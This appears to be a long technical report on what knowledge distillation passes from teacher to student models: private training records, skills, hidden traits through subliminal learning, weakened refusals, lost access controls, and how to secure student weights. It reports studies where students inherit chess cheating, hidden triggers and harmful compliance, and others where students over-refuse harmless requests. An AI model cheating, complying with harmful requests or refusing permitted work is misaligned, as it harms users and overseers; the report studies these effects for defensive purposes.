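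Suppose students' scores average 6 when the teacher trained on the record and 4 when it did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. A score of 5.5 from a real student is then about 2.7 times as likely if its teacher trained on the record as if it did not.

On average, distillation made the test less accurate. But for one record in twenty, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on a set of small images, less than 5 points on one set of tabular records, and less than 4 on another. The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student, and distillation gives the people they belong to almost no protection.

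In one example, the teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot labeled "bird". The researchers could tell this with 73% accuracy from the teacher's predictions on ten of the student's training images. Only two of the ten showed birds, but the others had similar red hues, and training on the parrot had shifted the teacher's predictions for them slightly toward "bird". More information leaked when the student's images included near-duplicates of the teacher's, so removing duplicates helps reduce the leak.

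The developer in the running example can't afford this test, because each stand-in teacher would cost as much to train as the real one. If the private data was used only in a short final stage of the teacher's training, the developer could repeat just that stage for each stand-in. Otherwise, it needs cheaper tests.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tried seven such tests on language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. Each teacher trained on 5,500 private examples and each student on 5,500 others. They report the AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random private example above a random example from outside the private set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The highest AUC for any student was 0.83, and the same test reached 0.98 on that student's teacher.

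The tests did much worse when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of outside records, they caught on average only 1.8% of the private records in students of the teacher OPT, while the best test on OPT itself caught 69%. The method used in variant B, training on sampled text, leaked more at such thresholds than the other methods. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the teacher included private sentences in its answers. They also report that student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens for 11.35% of the records they checked for memorisation, but this figure is not the share of the private data that leaked.

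A tester can look for private sentences in the teacher's output before any student exists. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for the curated examples that teach a model to follow instructions, reason or behave safely. They used OLMo 2, whose developer has published its training data. When they gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn, it wrote both questions and answers. They converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searched 939,000 training examples for the closest match.

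Many outputs were nearly identical to real examples. The researchers estimate that comparing the texts character by character would have missed at least nine in ten of these. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice question but changed some of the wrong options. The similarity was 0.99 when measured with embeddings but 0.70 when measured by character, below the usual threshold of 0.9. A search for exact copies is therefore a poor way to show that a set of answers contains no copied material.

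This experiment extracted data from the teacher, not from a student. It also required control over the markers, which a closed model's interface normally doesn't allow. But if a teacher reproduces its training data in its answers, anyone who distils it trains the student partly on that data.

Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, got a more reassuring result when they tested whether a teacher trained on a benchmark's test questions passes that unfair advantage on to a clean student, an effect known as data laundering. On six of eight classification benchmarks, any gain in the student's accuracy was statistically insignificant. They conclude that distillation largely removes contamination.

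These results are compatible because Luo and colleagues measured average accuracy, while Jagielski and colleagues looked at single records. Suppose 20 of 1,000 leaked test questions reach the student in usable form. Its accuracy would rise by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.5 points for a student that gets 80% right. If the questions were patients' records, though, the same leak would violate the privacy of 20 patients.

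A student that can already answer most of the questions also has little to gain from a leak. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that laundering grew as they made the test questions less like the training data. Finally, they studied classifiers, whereas a teacher that writes text can pass on a whole document in one answer. Their result is therefore reassuring for people who run benchmarks, but much less so for someone with a trade secret in the training data.

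### Skills

Students can come close to their teachers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, students with 1.3 billion, 300 million and 100 million parameters scored 98%, 93% and 83% as high as their 2.7-billion-parameter OPT teacher. Averages like these hide differences between tasks. Barbero and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with the same model trained on the original data:

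| Task | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The researchers think they extracted too few examples of the kind the instruction-following test requires. A student's skills depend on what its maker asked the teacher, so a tester should look at those prompts first.

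The teacher's own scores are a poor guide to what it can teach. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had small students answer the same questions several times, and checked whether the distillation loss favoured their right answers over their wrong ones. In mathematics, the loss favoured a wrong answer on 22% to 39% of questions, depending on the models. On one set of hard knowledge questions, it favoured a wrong answer 60% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 66% of the time with a 32-billion-parameter one.

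None of these figures separates what the teacher taught from what the student could already do. For that the tester needs an undistilled control, which is the same base model trained in the same way on the same prompts, but with answers that the base model wrote itself. The share of the teacher's lead that passed to the student is then

(student − control) / (teacher − control)

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. A student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers scored 44.1%, and a control trained on the base model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. The share of the gap between control and teacher that the student closed is (44.1 − 26.6) / (97.6 − 26.6), or about 25%. In Yu and colleagues' finance experiment, where a student that learned from its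 own outputs did as well as the distilled one, the share would be about zero.

Even this control can credit a teacher with too much, because any training target that spreads probability over several classes tends to help a student, whoever chose the spread. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, therefore swapped teachers. He built two classifiers of internet traffic with almost the same accuracy but different designs, distilled each into the same small network, and measured whether each student's scores resembled its own teacher's more than the other's:

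inheritance = [r(student, own teacher) − r(student, other teacher)] − [r(direct, own teacher) − r(direct, other teacher)]

Here r is a correlation and "direct" is the same network trained without a teacher. The second bracket subtracts the direct network's difference because one teacher may resemble every model more than the other teacher does. If the student correlates 0.80 with its own teacher and 0.74 with the other, and the direct network correlates 0.77 and 0.73, the differences are 0.06 and 0.04, so only 0.02 of the student's 0.06 comes from distillation.

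Abbasi registered ten predictions before seeing any test results, and the data supported two. Students took on their own teacher's pattern of scores, but only when Abbasi flattened the teacher's probabilities before training. They also picked up overconfidence from a teacher that relied on a misleading shortcut, even though they never saw it. By the main measures, they were no better at spotting unfamiliar traffic than a network trained with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others and needs no teacher. The design is worth copying, but the networks were tiny, so the results may not hold for language models.

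The amount of teacher data also matters, and a developer can measure its effect by training students on 1%, 10% and all of the teacher's answers. In the running example, the students trained on 1% and 10% would add only 11% to the cost of distillation. If the student trained on 1% gets most of the gain, limiting the number of answers would not have protected the skill.

### Traits that the training text never mentions

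The 11,000 answers in the letter-counting experiment were responses to everyday instructions, and the researchers had removed any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student had learned from answers unrelated to counting letters, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025 and call subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, then give it a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and ask it to continue the sequence. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student that starts from the same base model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it now often outputs "owl".

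Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. The reason is easiest to see for squared error and one small training step. Suppose earlier training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight does. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A student that takes a small step of size η to reduce this difference moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between its move and the teacher's is

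Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

The overlap is a sum of squares, which is never negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher's preferences about animals. If the student starts from different weights, its table J is also different, so the overlap is no longer a sum of squares and could have either sign.

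This argument applies to small steps from a shared start and doesn't establish how strong the effect will be. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher has only an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that covers instructions in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. The student also did not pick up traits from instructions for which no such vector worked, including those about raccoons and frogs.

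A single steering vector doesn't explain everything the student learned. In the best of the letter-counting experiments, the student reached 59.8%, while the best steering vector got the base model to 48.8%. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned only from this teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of the prompts with men's names. Another student, trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% for the base model.

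In one experiment, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary task that the student could not have seen before. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's top 32 probabilities for each token explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, while those of a student trained on text sampled from the teacher explained none. A developer with the teacher's probabilities, as in variant A, therefore has more reason to test for unexpected skills than the outsider in variant B.

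In all of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, teacher and student came from the same base model. The student in the running example starts from another developer's base, so the important question is whether traits also pass between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models and number sequences, and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did:

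| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to start from the same base model, but the effect is much stronger when they do. Sharing a base mattered less when the teacher graded the student's own text with full probabilities. The trait then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the unrelated teacher passed on more of it than a teacher built from the student's own base. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little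 from any of them. Nearly all the traits in this study were preferences for animals, so its results are weak evidence of what a trillion-parameter teacher would pass on.

Traits pass between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text. In experiments that Feng and colleagues review, a teacher with a fondness for something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and filters removed every answer that mentioned it. Students from other families still picked up the fondness. Later work found subtle traces of it in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often spot. So some of this transfer may be ordinary learning from hints that the filters missed.

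Researchers still disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. Feng and colleagues dispute this. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA correction named cats 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all trained did so 3% of the time. But with far more data, training all the weights passed on the trait too, and Tang and colleagues also saw it without LoRA. The student in the running example trains on 2 million answers, nearly 80 times the 25,800 examples used here, so finding no inherited trait in a small pilot would be weak evidence about the full run.

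Reading the training text is not a sufficient test. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used a teacher that loved dolphins to paraphrase ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases made students 19.1 points more likely to prefer dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely even when the text itself contradicted that preference. A tester has to question the student, and the choice of questions matters:

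- Feng and colleagues found students that named no animal when asked for a favourite, yet kept putting the teacher's animal into stories. They recommend using both direct questions and everyday tasks.
- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also came to like things related to the teacher's favourite, such as animals from the same group. The questions should therefore cover a trait's neighbours.
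- A trait may appear only in prompts that resemble the training prompts, according to work cited in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). Some questions should reuse the system prompt and format from training.

### A test plan for the running example

In variant A the developer has the teacher, its training data, the stored answers and the student, so it can run any test within its budget. It should also train two kinds of control from the published base, one on the base's own answers to the same prompts and one on answers from an open model about as capable as the teacher. Results vary between training runs, so it should train at least three students and three of each control. Including the computing needed to generate new answers, these nine runs should take little more than a thousandth of the computing used to train the base.

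| What to test | Comparison | Result that supports a lower label |
|---|---|---|
| Private records | Similar records that neither teacher nor student trained on | No close match in the answers by wording or embedding, and no membership test that does better than chance, even on the most exposed records |
| The guarded skill, finding flaws in software | Both kinds of control | The largest plausible gain is below a limit that the security staff set in advance |
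| Hidden traits | Both kinds of control | None, since this test concerns trust and not secrecy |

The developer will probably have to keep the private-code label unless it retrains the student on public prompts. The company's code is in the student's own training data, and Jagielski and colleagues found that distillation does little to protect such data.

The *guarded* label depends mainly on the skill test. Suppose the student solves 212 of 1,000 flaw-finding tasks, the control trained on the base's answers solves 205, and the security staff will accept a gain of up to 3 percentage points. The measured gain is 0.7 points, but the student fails because the 95% upper limit is about 3.7. With the same rates on 4,000 tasks, the upper limit would be about 2.2 and the student would pass. These limits account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and including differences between training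 runs would raise them.

The developer should then fine-tune the student and the controls on the same few hundred flaw-finding examples and test them again, because a student may have a skill that its first answers don't show. If the student beats the control trained on the base's answers but not the one trained on the open model's answers, it has gained something that anyone could get from the open model. That is also an argument for lowering the label, though the security staff may reasonably want to see the same result on the hardest tasks.

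Approving the student for use is a question of integrity. Finding no hidden traits supports approval, while finding them is a reason not to deploy the student, whatever its secrecy label. None of these tests changes the base model's licence or the scoring model's terms.

In variant B, the work is harder to divide. The outsider can run the skill and trait tests but doesn't have the teacher's private records. The provider has the records but may not have the student's weights, in which case it can run only the tests that work through an interface.

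Positive results are much stronger evidence than null ones, partly because a membership test may be too weak to detect a leak. On one OPT student that had trained on sampled text, Zhang and colleagues' seven tests gave AUCs from 0.58 to 0.77, so a tester who ran only the weakest would have found little evidence of a leak. Jagielski and colleagues' attack through the student's training images missed an existing leak, doing no better than chance, until they made two changes to the attack.

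Small samples are another problem. If a student fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, someone who tries 10,000 times might succeed 100 times. Habits that appear only under certain conditions are even easier to miss. If one test prompt in 1,000 contained a woman's name, a tester with 300 prompts would have only a 7% chance of seeing the French-speaking student reply in French.

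A developer can make a null result more convincing by checking that the tests work. It can train another student on the teacher's flaw reports and some private records, then give it to the testers without telling them which model it is. If they don't find both the skill and the records in that student, the developer should keep the *guarded* label on the real student and improve the tests.

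## Putting access controls and safeguards back

Most restrictions on a commercial model sit outside the model, and distillation copies none of them. Its effect on safeguards trained into the weights is harder to predict. In several experiments, student models lost refusal behavior they had before distillation, while in another, the student stayed without an unwanted ability more reliably than its teacher did.

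### Controls outside the model

When a customer queries a closed model, the provider's systems check the account, log the request and where it came from, and may screen both the request and the answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts what a provider can monitor into four groups: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, which network the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. Whoever runs the model sees all this, and that isn't always the developer. Requests to Claude through Amazon's cloud service go to Amazon, and Anthropic may see few or none of them. A developer's monitoring can therefore stop when its model moves to another host, and it never covers a student model running on an outsider's machines.

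Training data contains at most the visible effects of these systems. Suppose the provider's filter blocks 1,000 of the outsider's 2 million requests in variant B and returns a standard apology each time. If the outsider keeps the apologies, the student may learn to apologise in response to similar requests, but it will only be imitating the filter and will sometimes refuse requests the filter would allow or answer ones it would block. If the outsider deletes the apologies, as most people cleaning up a coding dataset would, the student won't learn to imitate the filter. A regional block leaves no text in the data, and nothing in an answer shows that it was logged.

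### When the person making the student has more access than its users

Suppose a company's teacher model has separate expert modules for engineering reports (domain A) and merger plans (domain B), and the company switches on only the modules each user may access. Priya is cleared for both domains and Tom only for A. Priya asks the teacher 20,000 questions about engineering, trains a student on the answers, and gives it to Tom's team.

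One of Priya's questions was whether to replace the pumps at the Hull plant. The teacher used the engineering reports and the merger plans, and its answer was no, because the company is selling the plant in March. If Tom had asked, the teacher would have used only the engineering reports, and its answer would have been yes, because the pumps are worn out. But when Tom asks the student the same question, he learns about the sale.

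The teacher worked correctly throughout. It checked Priya's permissions on all 20,000 queries, and she was entitled to every answer. The check disappeared in training, because the two models compute different things:

teacher: P(answer | question, permissions)

student: P(answer | question)

The student has one set of weights, trained on the answers the teacher gives to users cleared for both A and B, so it gives those answers to everyone. Under the join rule, its label is {A, B}, so Tom shouldn't have access to it.

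The obvious fixes don't work. Deleting questions about mergers misses this one, which is about pumps. Deleting answers that mention the sale may leave others that advise against spending money on Hull, which strongly hints at the sale. A login can control whether Tom uses the student, but not which parts of its weights he can access. Priya could train the student to refuse merger questions, but that would be a learned tendency rather than a permission check, and Tom didn't ask about a merger.

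Generating the answers again from an account cleared only for A does work. The merger module then stays off, and the student's label is {A} as long as nothing else in its training came from B. Priya can have a second student for her own use.

Withdrawing access is also harder with a student. If Priya loses her clearance for B on Friday, the teacher stops using the merger plans to answer her from her next query on, but the student on her laptop keeps answering as before until somebody deletes it.

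### An asymmetry proposed in theory

Refusals sit in the teacher's weights and show in its answers, so a student could in principle learn them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, propose that they usually transfer less well than abilities do. They write K for a model's useful capabilities and G for the properties that make it governable, such as consistent refusals and stability over long reasoning. For a teacher T and a student S, their capability–governance asymmetry is the pattern in which

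Δ(K(S), K(T)) is small, but Δ(G(S), G(T)) is not

where Δ is the difference between the two models. Their remedy is to design teachers whose abilities depend on internal stability constraints, so that a student couldn't come close in K without also coming close in G.

Wei and Shu propose a framework but report no experiments, and they withhold the definitions needed to compute their constraints as trade secrets. The notation is still useful because using it requires two comparisons between teacher and student, while most developers make only one. However, when a student refuses less than its teacher, the notation doesn't distinguish between a failure to learn refusals and a loss of refusals that the base model had, which need different repairs.

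### Do refusals pass to the student?

A teacher's lack of refusals can pass to a student through harmless text. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered two teachers internally so that they complied with more harmful requests, and did so at several strengths. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, with and without the alteration. The researchers trained students on these answers and gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests from a test set called JailbreakBench. The table gives the number that each model complied with, leaving out the weakest alteration, which had little effect:

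| Alteration to the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

At the strongest setting, the Llama student inherited 32% of its teacher's change, or (33 − 2)/(97 − 1), and the Qwen student inherited 61%, or (60 − 6)/(92 − 4). The Llama student's compliance stayed low until its teacher complied with nearly everything, while the Qwen student's rose steadily.

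Nobody reading the training text would have expected this, so it is another case of subliminal learning. But every student started from the same model as its teacher. Such effects are much weaker between unrelated models, so the student in the running example should be less exposed. Also, at the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled. Konig and colleagues did not test a random alteration of the same size, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the teacher, regardless of how it was done.

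Distillation can weaken a student's safeguards even when the teacher has had safety training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to distill larger models into smaller ones from the same family. The teachers and students had all had safety training, but after distillation the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded against the students rose from 12% to 40% for Llama, from 18% to 31% for Qwen and from 12% to 20% for Gemma.

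Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, with no teacher, also caused damage. It took Qwen to 32%, so Qwen's teacher made no real difference. Llama reached 23% with ordinary fine-tuning, so distillation did add to the damage in its case. Leaving out the formatting markers that separate the user's turns from the model's reduced the losses, but the students also gained less in usefulness.

Neither experiment was an attempt to teach refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such an attempt in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on them. On a separate test, the teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. With training, the Gemma student's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0%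 to 21.6% and the Qwen student's from 5.7% to 8.3%. The Llama student's rise was too small to distinguish from noise. All three students also got worse at school mathematics.

The researchers suspect that the style of the refusals caused the decline. An automatic count classed 57% as simple refusals and 33% as careful discussions of harmful subjects that stayed just within safe limits. Removing the careful discussions reversed the decline in two of the three students. A small student may learn from them to discuss dangerous subjects without learning the judgement that keeps the teacher's answers safe.

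Reasoning traces raise a similar problem, because a trace can waver or include harmful details before it reaches a proper refusal. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model trained on such "safe" responses still produced harmful ones. Even the best safety classifiers have trouble spotting mild wavering, and the paper looks for ways to reduce such reasoning during distillation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests that a student model imitating traces may pick up "the form of deliberation without its full function".

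### Distilling a teacher that has had an ability suppressed

The best evidence in distillation's favour concerns abilities that a developer has tried to remove. Developers call this unlearning, and it usually only hides the ability, which comes back after a little further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student would inherit the hidden ability:

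1. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean.
2. They suppressed its Korean with a standard unlearning method.
3. They distilled this teacher into a student with random starting weights.
4. They trained teacher and student on Korean again, and compared how fast each one learned it.

The student learned Korean much more slowly than the teacher recovered it, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never trained on Korean. The result was similar when the researchers suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

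Another of their experiments shows why the random start mattered. They trained the original bilingual model to match the outputs of a model that had never been trained on Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly because the ability was still in its weights.

This affects the student in the running example, which starts from a base trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the base knows something dangerous, distilling a teacher that has unlearned it won't remove it from the student. Starting from random weights would avoid this, but the developer would have to repeat nearly all of the training. Lee and colleagues offer a compromise that damages the suppressed model's weights with noise and then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest setting, it matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing. On a more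 realistic test, involving knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons, it again slowed relearning, but it lowered general knowledge by nearly 5 points and did no better overall than some rival methods.

These findings make sense if a student mostly learns the behavior its teacher shows in the training data and otherwise keeps what it started with. A hidden ability that never shows in the teacher's answers usually doesn't transfer, and refusals usually don't either if the training prompts include no harmful requests. The main exception is subliminal learning between models that share a base model.

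### Distilled models that companies have released

The most studied examples are the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released in January 2025. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the telecoms company China Unicom, compares each one with the model it started from. In one test, the models had to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions. In the other, the team asked them risky questions directly and counted the harmful replies.

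| Starting model | Risky content identified, before → after | Harmful replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

The paper emphasizes the decline in the first test, where four of the six models got worse overall and all six got worse at spotting discrimination. But harmful replies became rarer in four of the six models. Distillation tended to help models that started out weak and hurt those that started out strong, which would make sense if it pulled them all towards a common standard.

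R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts in a test that Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite, so its students provide little evidence about whether a strict teacher's refusals would survive distillation. The China Unicom tests were also in Chinese and used categories, such as "violation of values", that other developers might not use.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, audited open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters against the ordinary versions of the same models. For distilled models the safety score, which is the share of adversarial prompts that failed to get a harmful response, fell from 80% to 20%. Other measures moved differently:

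- Toxic language stayed close to the baseline, at 20% against 18%.
- Under prompts that encouraged them to reveal personal data, distilled models leaked it 50% of the time, against 97% for the ordinary models.
- They refused to answer 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5%.

So these students complied with more harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones. A single "safety" score would hide that. Their mathematics scores improved and reflected neither change. Kini and colleagues want developers to publish safety and capability results together.

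### The White House memo

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on what it calls adversarial distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

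The research supports part of this. A distiller ends up without the controls the provider runs outside the model, and the student model's refusals may be weak. But "strip" is an odd word for controls that were never in the student, and weak refusals don't show that anyone weakened them "deliberately". In the experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, refusals eroded although nobody wanted them to.

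Nobody has published a measurement of how much protection these campaigns removed. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports a tough American response, concedes that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were distilled. Budathoki and colleagues call the effect of distillation on safety "under-studied". According to CNAS, outsiders can't easily measure what distillation adds to a Chinese model's abilities because they would have to train the model twice, with and without the distilled data, and they lack the data, the model and the money. Distillation's effect on the model's safeguards is hard to measure for the same reasons.

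### What to rebuild, and how a gap shows

The developer in variant A can route the student's traffic through the accounts, logs and filters it already runs for the teacher, while the outsider in variant B has to build or buy its own.

Restoring refusals takes retraining, which the evidence suggests is feasible. Zhang, Lei and colleagues retrained R1 and its six students on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with ordinary reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by about 18 points, with no notable loss of reasoning. Training on another model's safe answers is riskier. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), an R1 student trained on a Qwen model's data gained 25.3% in safety but got worse at reasoning, and the paper recommends having the student write its own refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses the model from before it lost its safeguards as the teacher for harmful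 requests, and the current model as the teacher for ordinary work. That would suit the running example only if the published base refused harmful requests to begin with.

A student trained to copy a teacher's refusals can also learn its excess caution. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), one teacher initially refused 32% of harmless requests and its student only 10%, so matching the teacher exactly would have made the student less useful. However, the teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused almost all of 805 harmless instructions, and its student did not become overcautious.

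A test of refusals should therefore include harmless requests. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* uses 1,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, with 250 in each half worded plainly and 250 in the style of an attack. It counts how often the student correctly refuses or answers, so a student that refuses everything scores 50%, the same as one that refuses nothing.

| Control | What to rebuild | How a gap shows |
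|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A check on every request that the user is cleared for the student's whole label | A user cleared only for A gets an answer containing an invented fact that the company planted in B |
| Withdrawal of access | A list of every copy of the student and who holds it | Someone who has lost clearance still gets answers |
| Regional limits | A block at whichever host runs the student | The log shows requests from a barred region, or there is no log |
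| Monitoring | A record of users, requests and answers, and someone to review it | The operator hears of misuse from outsiders and can't tell who was responsible |
| Filters | Screening of requests and answers | The student's system answers requests that the teacher's system blocked |
| Refusals | Safety retraining, then tests against both the teacher and the starting model | The student complies with more harmful requests than either, or refuses more harmless ones |
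| Removed abilities | Removal from the student's own weights, not only from the teacher's | The ability returns after brief training on the subject |

The first five controls work only while the developer or a trusted host runs the student. Anyone who has the weights can run the student without those controls and train away its refusals. The refusal tests need repeating after every later round of training, even on harmless data, which weakened all three of Budathoki and colleagues' students.

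## Setting the security level of the student's weights

Most of these controls fail once somebody steals the student's weights, so the developer has to decide how well to guard them. It can give the student the same security level as the teacher, or set the level by what the student can do. In their published rules, the leading developers lean towards the second option but hardly mention distilled models.

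### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the usual scale, which has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
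| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | The most capable cyber institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even SL5 is defined cautiously. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the level into concrete requirements, describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" such attacks.

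RAND concentrates on weights partly because a thief who has them needs little else. Rebuilding a model takes data, algorithms and computing power, but running a stolen one takes only its architecture and enough computing power to generate text. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets. Few people need to read the whole file, so a developer can put it behind interfaces that resist copying, and frontier models fill terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice.

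Distillation reduces that last advantage. At 8 bits per parameter, the teacher in the running example takes up 1 terabyte and the student 32 gigabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about 22 hours to copy the teacher and 43 minutes to copy the student. The student also fits on a single large AI processor. Because the levels describe attackers rather than particular measures, keeping the student at SL3 may require tighter limits on outgoing traffic than keeping the teacher there.

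RAND suggests that security measures could depend on "the assessed risk of each model", and that developers could apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. It doesn't assign security levels to particular models.

### What decides the level at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. For "AI systems with the ability to" significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, or that dramatically speed up research, it recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4".

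These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those in its existing ASL-3 standard to more kinds of misuse. Since May 2025, the security part of that standard has not required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

The policy has no rule for derived, smaller or distilled models. It mentions distillation only in its change log, which records that in October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less dangerous models from distillation attacks, because they had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. The policy does require Anthropic's regular risk reports to cover every publicly deployed model, but they must cover an internal model only if its risks "significantly exceed" those already reported. A student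 that is weaker than its teacher and never leaves the company might therefore never appear in a report. Anthropic still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current on December 2, 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also classifies models by capability. Its critical levels are "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm in a given way. Origin and size matter only at an earlier stage, when the company uses "provenance, size, modality", and benchmark scores to decide whether a new version needs another full assessment. It may run the same check on non-frontier models, which could include a student. The risk assessment rules do not treat distilled models separately, and a model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk.

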